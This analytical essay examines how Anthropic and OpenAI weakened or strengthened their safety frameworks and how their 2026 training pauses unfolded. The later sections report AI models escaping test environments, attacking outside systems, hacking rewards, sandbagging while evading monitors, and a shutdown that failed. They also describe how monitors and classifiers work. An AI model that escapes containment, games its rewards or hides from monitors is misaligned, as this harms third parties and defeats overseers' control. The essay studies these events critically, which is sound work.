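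If a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff studied the result. If they confirmed it, training would not resume until the company had defined that level and could guard the model against theft. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. But even this version, the strictest, let staff conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue.

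Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", which addresses the sceptics' argument about money. It wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not justify a dangerous model of its own. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments before using that exception.

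Anthropic expected the ASL-3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It switched on its ASL-3 protections 20 months later.

### The first rewrite, October 2024

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept its central promise, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. All its models were still at ASL-2, so no pause was imminent.

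Anthropic also loosened several of the underlying rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. The ability to self-replicate would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically, but would lead to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first set, needed ASL-3 protections.

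Other rules became stricter. The company added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research. It also reversed the burden of proof. Under the first version, it acted when a model passed a particular test, but now it had to make the case that each model was far enough below every threshold.

Alongside the new version, Anthropic published a list of ways it had broken or stretched the old one. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The new policy relaxed both rules. The stakes were low and the reasons were good, even though relaxing rules it had just broken looks bad. Rushing makes tests worse, and nobody could measure the margin reliably. Publishing the list also suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide a retreat.

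Two other changes matter more for a pause. GovAI points out that version 2 broadened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its protections if any other developer posed a serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that situation, which is very close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023.

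The promise about finances also disappeared. By version 2.2, Anthropic promised only to run exercises for incidents, including a training pause, and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about pauses. Anthropic gave no reason for dropping the financial promise, and its log of notable changes does not list the edit. The edit is among the most relevant in the policy's history to whether the company could afford to stop.

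### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, with tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know the next threshold before reaching it. On 31 March 2025 it dropped this rule, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. The same revision added a threshold for AI that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Less than two months later Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time. It never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, by GovAI's account.

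The second change narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. In 2023, the standard meant that criminals would probably fail to steal a model and that even a government could succeed only at significant expense. By March 2025, the standard no longer covered governments that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic still promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

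On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the insider threat covered by its ASL-3 security standard to "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from people with no access to the systems that process model weights. The standard no longer covered anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time, and these were the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that the danger at this level came from many people getting hold of a model without safeguards and using it to make weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. The second was that the danger from AI that automates research came from the model sabotaging the company's work, which doesn't require theft. The second reason is sound. The first is probably right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but Anthropic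 can fix a jailbreak, and it could never recall a stolen model that somebody had posted online.

The edit affected the rule on pausing. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic was training a model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause until that security was in place. Meeting the security standard alone was enough to continue, so an easier standard made a pause less likely. Anthropic adopted the easier standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. By then, it must have had a good idea of what its security could and could not stop.

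The old wording might not have forced a pause either, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures they judged equally safe. But this revision fits the sceptics' prediction best, because it was narrow and late, and it removed a requirement just as the requirement came into use.

### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

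Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped the promise not to train without adequate safeguards and replaced it with two lists, one of plans and one of recommendations. GovAI quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as calling the move away from implied unilateral pauses "the biggest change".

News coverage, such as Semafor's report, focused on competition as the reason for the change. But Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a dilemma it expected to face.

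In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic also gave reasons drawn from experience. It had imagined that a model would clearly cross a threshold and that the evidence would then persuade governments and other companies to act, but in biology the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that a stronger model is out before they finish.

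Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the protections for later levels looked unachievable for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would betray the spirit of the policy.

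GovAI describes another justification, which is that people have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so brings enormous costs or even a pause. This argument is serious, but it is also uncomfortable for Anthropic because it implies that such pressure might have swayed the company's judgement of its own models.

### How close the models were in February 2026

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported on its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model fell short of the relevant threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it wrote that ruling out that ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

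Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which had previously been the next step up. Under the old rules, crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the danger from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry provide such explanations.

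Crossing the lower threshold would not by itself have stopped training, because the security it required was already in place. Anthropic had also promised sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. The higher threshold was the main obstacle. For models that crossed it, the old policy required at least enough security to stop theft by governments, and training one without that security would have broken the policy's central promise. Version 3 moved this requirement to the list of recommendations.

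Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on the day the new policy took effect. The shared date may be chance, since a policy rewrite of this size takes months. Still, Anthropic was finishing its strongest model yet while it worked on removing the promise.

The new version also omitted cyberattacks, which the old one had listed as an ability to watch, and GovAI found no explanation for this. Six weeks later, Anthropic held Mythos back from the public because it was so good at hacking. This was the company's most conspicuous act of restraint that spring, and no threshold in its policy required it. That supports Anthropic's view that people writing rules in advance are poor at predicting where the danger will come from, but it also means that nobody could have predicted the restraint by reading the policy.

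Later revisions were smaller. In April, after readers questioned the text, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover. In July it narrowed the research threshold again. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without help from AI, but AI kept it steady, then AI would be doubling the rate of progress. Under the July text this does not count, because a steady rate gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it excludes a situation Anthropic might quite plausibly face.

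### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did, and that people had relied on it. His best evidence is what employees used to say. When a critic complained that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. When the company changed the policy, a board member used the same image to describe what it was giving up.

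The formal defence is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that they would not move. Mowshowitz finds this hard to reconcile with a plain reading of Hubinger's comment. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force the company to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and its probability had fallen to about zero by April 2026.

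Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the rule just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to drop it but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly changing the text just before a release. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" by 2026.

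GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They think dropping it openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception for careless rivals. They had already thought a pause unlikely. But they say a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious and might have spurred others to act, and that one of the new risk reports will not have that effect if it concludes the risk is too high while the company carries on. They also worry that other labs will drop their promises too, without publishing such reports.

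Mowshowitz has committed to saying publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris, that it would soon update its framework, so the April revision was not a sudden response to one test result. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also began to publish reports on how well its safeguards worked.

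Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and had made considering these risks voluntary. Critics also disliked a clause that gave OpenAI more room to respond to a careless competitor. Anthropic had broadened a similar clause of its own six months earlier.

The Decoder notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That suggests commercial pressure on testing, but it isn't evidence that a model was about to trigger a halt. In August 2026, 16 months after the update, OpenAI first said that it could not rule out a Critical model, and the text still included the instruction to halt development then.

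The rewrite that OpenAI promised that month will be a clearer test, because the company has now designated Astra as Critical and will write the new rules knowing which model they apply to and what safeguards it has. The change will look like a correction if the new text specifies the protections that the old one left blank, but removing the instruction to halt would give sceptics their clearest example yet of a lab weakening its promises.

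### Protections applied early

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the main evidence on the other side. The company's policy required it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show otherwise, and in May 2025 it did so. Nine months later it still had no firm evidence that the danger was real, but it had built and kept improving classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it developed them because of the policy.

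In August 2026, OpenAI also acted before it was certain, pausing some internal work on Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the designation.

Several release requirements now also apply at earlier stages. For example, Google DeepMind conducts reviews before large-scale internal use. Anthropic must now analyse an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models already covered. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its independent Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report.

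These additions show that frameworks can get stronger as well as weaker. But Anthropic itself says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". The early protections show that a lab will act on uncertain evidence when the burden of acting is reasonable.

### Convenience or correction?

| | **What became weaker** | **What became stronger** | **How close the models were** |
|---|---|---|---|
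| **Anthropic, October 2024** | Test intervals, safety margin, exception for careless rivals | Burden of proof, new threshold for AI research | All still at ASL-2 |
| **Anthropic, March 2025** | Duty to define the next level in advance | New threshold for state weapons programmes | Under two months before ASL-3 protections |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Disinformation testing, clause about rivals | Reports on safeguards | 16 months before a possible Critical model |
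| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Security against insiders with access | Nothing | Same month as ASL-3 protections |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Promise not to train without safeguards | Risk reports that include internal models | Two weeks after a threshold became hard to rule out |

If labs were revising their rules because they had learned more, their changes should not depend much on when a rule was about to apply, and they should make some burdensome rules stricter. If they were acting in their own interest, they would loosen burdensome rules shortly before they applied. Anthropic's record fits the second pattern better. It mostly strengthened duties to test, document and disclose, which take up employees' time, and mostly weakened duties concerning security and stopping, which could have delayed its next model. The thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025 were an exception, since they would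 have been very burdensome to meet, but it removed or raised the most demanding of them before any model had officially reached one.

Timing alone cannot show why a company changed its promises, because a company also learns most about a rule when it first tries to follow it. Anthropic could hardly have discovered in 2023 that biology tests would be inconclusive. It helps to ask whether the stated reason for a change was new. The ambiguous test results and the extent of the political disappointment were new, but Anthropic had already considered competition from careless rivals in the first version of its policy and refused to treat it as an excuse.

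The new knowledge is a good reason for Anthropic to stop listing detailed protections for models that do not exist yet. But the company could have dropped the lists and still promised to pause if it judged one of its own models too dangerous to continue. Only the argument about rivals explains why it dropped that promise too.

An outside review of each change would have helped to distinguish between the two readings. Anthropic's board must approve revisions after consulting the trust, but no version of the policy has required independent experts to examine a change before it takes effect. Such a review would have been most useful for the insider rule of May 2025. A security specialist with access to the company's systems could have established whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard, and so whether the edit spared it a pause.

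## OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide for the first time how to apply its instruction to halt a Critical model. It had already stopped some training because its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The August pause therefore combined a response to that accident with a response to a test result, and OpenAI stopped different things in each case.

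### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

After the accident, OpenAI immediately suspended research work in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had restored a limited, safer way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. Some could restart under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

The two-week pause affected more valuable work, since it applied to RL training on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI had good reason to stop RL in particular. Its investigation of the July incident found that training may have reinforced the behaviour behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents whose tools were missing or broken increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and some earned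 rewards for it. One agent, asked to recreate a program, broke into the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding. More training in the same environments could have strengthened this behaviour.

OpenAI's post gave no dates for the two-week halt. The halt had probably ended before the public heard of it, since Condon places it in July and OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August. OpenAI had hinted at it earlier that month at Black Hat, a security conference, where Michael Dalton of its technical staff said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

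On 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. It announced a partial pause of Astra work the next day. On 18 August OpenAI still had not moved a "significant number" of Astra workloads to better-protected systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. This part of the pause responded to a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. It was also the easiest part to limit, because Astra work that met OpenAI's new security requirements could continue.

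The order of events suggests that the Hugging Face accident caused the two-week pause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. If the pause began in July, it began before OpenAI had its worrying results about Astra. OpenAI also wrote in September that it had paused for two weeks after the accident to harden its training infrastructure.

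OpenAI alone decided when each kind of work could resume. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay.

The 20% cost of the new monitoring applies to inference, the computing a model uses to produce output, not to the whole training run. In RL, a model's attempts at tasks are inference, but the adjustments that follow are not. If computing for the attempts in a run cost $10 million, monitoring would add about $2 million, and the adjustments would cost the same as before. OpenAI said the figure varies substantially between workloads.

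The monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity for every small piece of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that used tools.

### The largest run and Astra's release

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned RL run would wait while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused" on 28 August and announced this on 1 September, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI said it restarted the large run because the new safety and security requirements were in place.

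OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether the large run had begun, since "planned" implies that it had not and "restart" implies that it had. OpenAI also did not say when the hold began. If it began with the two-week pause in July, it lasted roughly a month.

The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI could finish Astra itself in the meantime. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and wrote that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that executives suggested the launch could mark the arrival of AGI. At first OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development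 and release, but it had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much time it lost.

OpenAI had some evidence that the delay helped. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July incident, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never attacked them.

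However, OpenAI was testing for a failure it already knew about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These findings make Astra's good results a little less reassuring, although they came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors.

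### Did OpenAI follow its "Critical" clause?

Fortune wrote in August that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's conduct only loosely matches that commitment.

OpenAI acted before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, sooner than the clause required. It had also paused training on other models, which the clause does not require.

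But a literal reading of the clause requires OpenAI to halt all development of Astra, and it never did so, even when it confirmed the designation on 1 September. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large run for Astra's successors.

A defender of OpenAI could reply that the company met the condition for ending a halt almost immediately. On 7 August it listed new controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. If that list counted as the missing standard, even a literal halt could have ended the day it began. After that, pausing each piece of work until it met the new controls reasonably followed the framework's separate rule on safeguards during development.

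OpenAI did not call the list its Critical standard, and it was still putting the controls in place when it published the list. This weakens the defence because outsiders cannot identify a moment when the company met the condition.

OpenAI asked whether each job was running in a secure enough place, while the clause's test is whether a model has become too dangerous to develop without a new standard of protection. OpenAI's question is easier to answer and probably more useful for preventing another break-out. But engineers can usually make a computer system secure enough to satisfy their own company within a few weeks. A halt based on what the model can do might last much longer, because it might have to continue until somebody learned how to make such a model safe.

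The clause would not have prevented the July accident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. The other model, an internal research system that was the main source of the attack, had no Critical rating either, since Astra was the first model to receive one. OpenAI stopped work after July because of something its models had done, although no threshold in its framework had required it to.

### The September halt

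The next escape came on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. An internal research model got out of a training environment that should have been offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. Five days later OpenAI published a report on the incident and announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

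Early news reports, such as Condon's, linked the halt to the agents' conduct on federal websites, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours before. OpenAI's own report links it to the escape of 20 September. The bad publicity may have influenced the timing or breadth of the announcement, but the escape also gave the company a new reason to stop.

OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier ones, according to the Chinese state television report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). Yet it stopped a broad range of work. It may have grown more cautious because part of its new safety system had failed. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If this alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute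 rule to apply, the run continued about five times as long as the rule allowed.

How much training stopped is less certain. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says that RL training and internal use of the most advanced models resumed, but does not mention pretraining. A model in pretraining has no tools to break out with, so OpenAI may have seen no need to pause pretraining. Work on products continued. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

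Reuters reported that training resumed on 1 October, six days after the incident report. The halt therefore lasted at most 11 days, even if OpenAI stopped everything on the day of the escape. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its last announcement would have thought its frontier training was still on hold.

The halt may have set OpenAI back more than its length suggests, because OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped. It plans a new run with improvements to alignment instead. TechSpot describes the model only as an internal research model, so it is unclear whether it came from the large run restarted on 28 August. If it did, OpenAI discarded more than three weeks of its most important training, but if it came from a small experiment, the loss was minor.

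OpenAI set itself clearer conditions for restarting than it had in August. It would first validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It assigned this testing to teams of its own AI agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents found ways to escape from isolated virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access from frontier training. Because the tests found real flaws, OpenAI had better grounds for restarting than its own confidence.

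However, OpenAI also designed the tests and judged the results. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The government was unwilling to demand stricter checks. In the week of the halt, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

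### Restraint or repair?

Some people think these pauses prove that a lab will stop its most valuable work. OpenAI interrupted training on the models it planned to release next and held back its largest planned RL run. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, conceded in August that OpenAI had halted something important.

Another interpretation is that OpenAI repaired a fault, as any firm would have done. A carmaker that stops its assembly line to fix faulty brakes has not shown that it would ever give up making cars. OpenAI's models had attacked other companies, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its training was also rewarding some models for cheating, which makes them worse products as well as more dangerous. Mowshowitz's best guess was that the misalignment had become so visible that OpenAI had to respond.

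Some of the company's earlier conduct supports this reading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a smaller case in which staff used a new model for long tasks and saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It had also seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the broad halts came only afterwards.

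The two readings differ partly over what went wrong in July. If security failed, better isolation fixed the problem. The AI news site Transformer instead called the incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", because the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal. Nolan reported that Redwood Research similarly described OpenAI's agents as seeking high scores and did not find a longer-term scheme. On that view, better isolation would not remove the cause, so OpenAI also had to change what its models learned in training.

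OpenAI appears to have accepted this, since it held back the largest run partly to gather more evidence of alignment, which went beyond fixing a security hole. But OpenAI lifted the hold after ten more days, and within a month another model had escaped. This escape suggests that OpenAI had not yet solved the underlying problem. It does not prove that the restart was reckless, because the escaped model may have had nothing to do with the large run.

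OpenAI's actions in September are some evidence against the claim that any firm would have done the same. By the time OpenAI published its incident report, it had already blocked the model's escape route with two independent layers of protection. A less careful company could have continued training at that point, but OpenAI paused its most capable models while it searched for other routes, and it found several.

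On balance, most of what OpenAI did can be explained as repair, if repair includes looking for faults that have not yet caused an accident. The restrictions on Astra fit that explanation less well because Astra had not attacked anyone, but they allowed much of its development to continue. In both episodes, OpenAI resumed its most important training once it judged that its fixes were ready. Neither episode shows what the company would do if it could not find a fix.

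Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan shortly before the September halt that the summer's pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought the labs still lacked serious preventative controls. The failed shutdown on 20 September supported his point about controls.

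The September halt was no more predictable than the first. Condon reported that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, but the company has not said exactly what would trigger a pause or how long it would last. That makes it hard for other labs to plan a matching pause. The delayed announcements make it harder still, since a rival cannot join a pause it learns about only after it has ended.

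## Anthropic's training pause and delays in 2026

Anthropic's summer pause looks much like OpenAI's. It followed incidents in which models accessed computers without permission, and most of the work resumed once the company built new controls. The delay Anthropic announced in November followed no known accident. The company had also held back some of its work in the spring, but the public did not learn of this until the end of August.

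### A rollback and a freeze in the spring

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before these behaviors appeared and changed the training environments that had caused them.

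By then the company was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training can teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

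Anthropic froze changes to the environments but did not say that it had stopped training, so this was not strictly a pause. The same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

All this comes from Anthropic's own account, which it published after an embarrassing accident, when it had good reason to show how careful it had been. But Anthropic also admits unflattering facts, such as the accidental training on chains of thought, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

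### The July incidents

In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done the same. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment run by an outside company, with their safeguards off to show their full abilities. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but somebody had left it open by mistake. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

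The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute's October analysis, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was "motivated reasoning", in which a model that believed it was in a simulation may have explained away evidence that it was not. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do real harm to complete a narrow task. The institute's later work suggests that motivated reasoning played a smaller part, at least in the institute's own case. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the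 test, the model attacked no less often.

Recklessness was a reason to examine training as well as testing, because Anthropic suspected that a model rewarded for cheating in training becomes reckless elsewhere. To test this, it deliberately trained one of its large models on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. The same model did nothing as bad before this training, and neither did several Claude models already on the market. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour, but the experiment suggests that more training in faulty environments could have made another incident more likely.

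### What stopped in the late summer

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped training those models in what it called higher-risk RL environments. Nolan reported in September that the company had "paused training of unreleased models", which is too broad. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) was more accurate. Anthropic did not say how much of its RL training used the paused environments or give a figure for the cost.

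Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a modified version, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

Anthropic decided for itself when to restart. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still off awaiting human review, and others awaiting a better classifier. These conditions are more specific than a general statement of confidence, but nobody outside the company checked whether it had met them.

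The post of 31 August described changes made "over the past month", so the pause was probably under way on 14 August, when Anthropic published its report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The pause and the report are compatible, since the company may have regarded a partial halt as one of its safeguards. But newspaper readers in mid-August would have thought OpenAI was about to pause and Anthropic was not, when both had already stopped some of their training.

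Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* welcomed the pauses as a start but complained that AI companies could pose as champions of safety without taking "any meaningful initiative". It pointed to Anthropic's carefully worded wish for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The summer pause is weak evidence against this complaint, because by then Anthropic had incidents to explain and a rival had already paused. The spring freeze is stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave up a month of changes to its training environments when no outsider was asking it to.

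### What Amodei's November essay put off

News reports on the 30 November essay disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Ortutay reported a delay in training, as did Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Eadicicco (2026) reported a delay in release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company would put off a model's release and limit its use by employees for six weeks.

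The reports differ because Amodei described several measures, and some reporters ran them together.

| Measure | What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed pretraining** | The start of training for the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| **Paused releases** | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough |
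| **Limited internal rollout** | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring |
| **Waiting period** | Use of each new frontier model in research on improving capabilities | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The six weeks apply to pretraining. The paused releases and the limited rollout must concern other models that already exist, since Anthropic cannot release a model or give it to employees before it has begun to train it. The passage that Johnson quotes gives no date for the releases. They depend on Anthropic's misuse-detection programs, which the company found were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

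Anthropic has paused a release before. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei says the company held Mythos back for four months. Limiting how much its own staff use a model is less common, and it addresses a danger that withholding a release does not. Mythos's worst behaviour appeared only after staff began using it. A slower rollout to staff gives the company time to find such behaviour while fewer people depend on the model and it has access to fewer systems.

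Such a restriction also slows Anthropic's own work immediately, because Claude writes much of the company's code. How much depends on which uses Anthropic restricted and for how long, but Amodei specified neither and did not name the model. He described the restriction in the past tense, so it may have ended before he announced it.

### A delay without an accident

In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "proactively", not in response to an incident or a serious suspicion of one. Anthropic delayed because it had decided that the next generation of models would need better alignment and security than the company had at the time.

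That makes the delay a different kind of evidence from the summer's pauses. After a break-out, any competent company would stop to find the flaw that allowed it, and could resume once the flaw was fixed. Anthropic had no such flaw to fix in this case. It had to set a higher standard than it was already meeting, then lose time because it fell short. Sceptics who expect labs to stop only after a public accident would not have predicted this.

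But Anthropic was under pressure even without having had an accident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been the company's allies. In the days before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. Democrats had also just won the House of Representatives, and their leader had promised in September to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps a "demonstration of our belief" in the laws he proposes in the same essay, so he clearly meant legislators to notice.

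His denial also rules out only an incident, not a worrying test result, as the reason for the decision. Nolan mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, but she reports nothing connecting them to the delay. If a test result did play a part, stopping because of it before anybody got hurt is what the safety frameworks were supposed to achieve.

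### How much is six weeks?

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, Ortutay reports. At that rate, a six-week delay would forgo about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier.

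However, the delay applies to one pretraining run. Anthropic can still run smaller experiments and do more RL on models it has already pretrained. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its time and compute to train them further, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they didn't know the original schedule.

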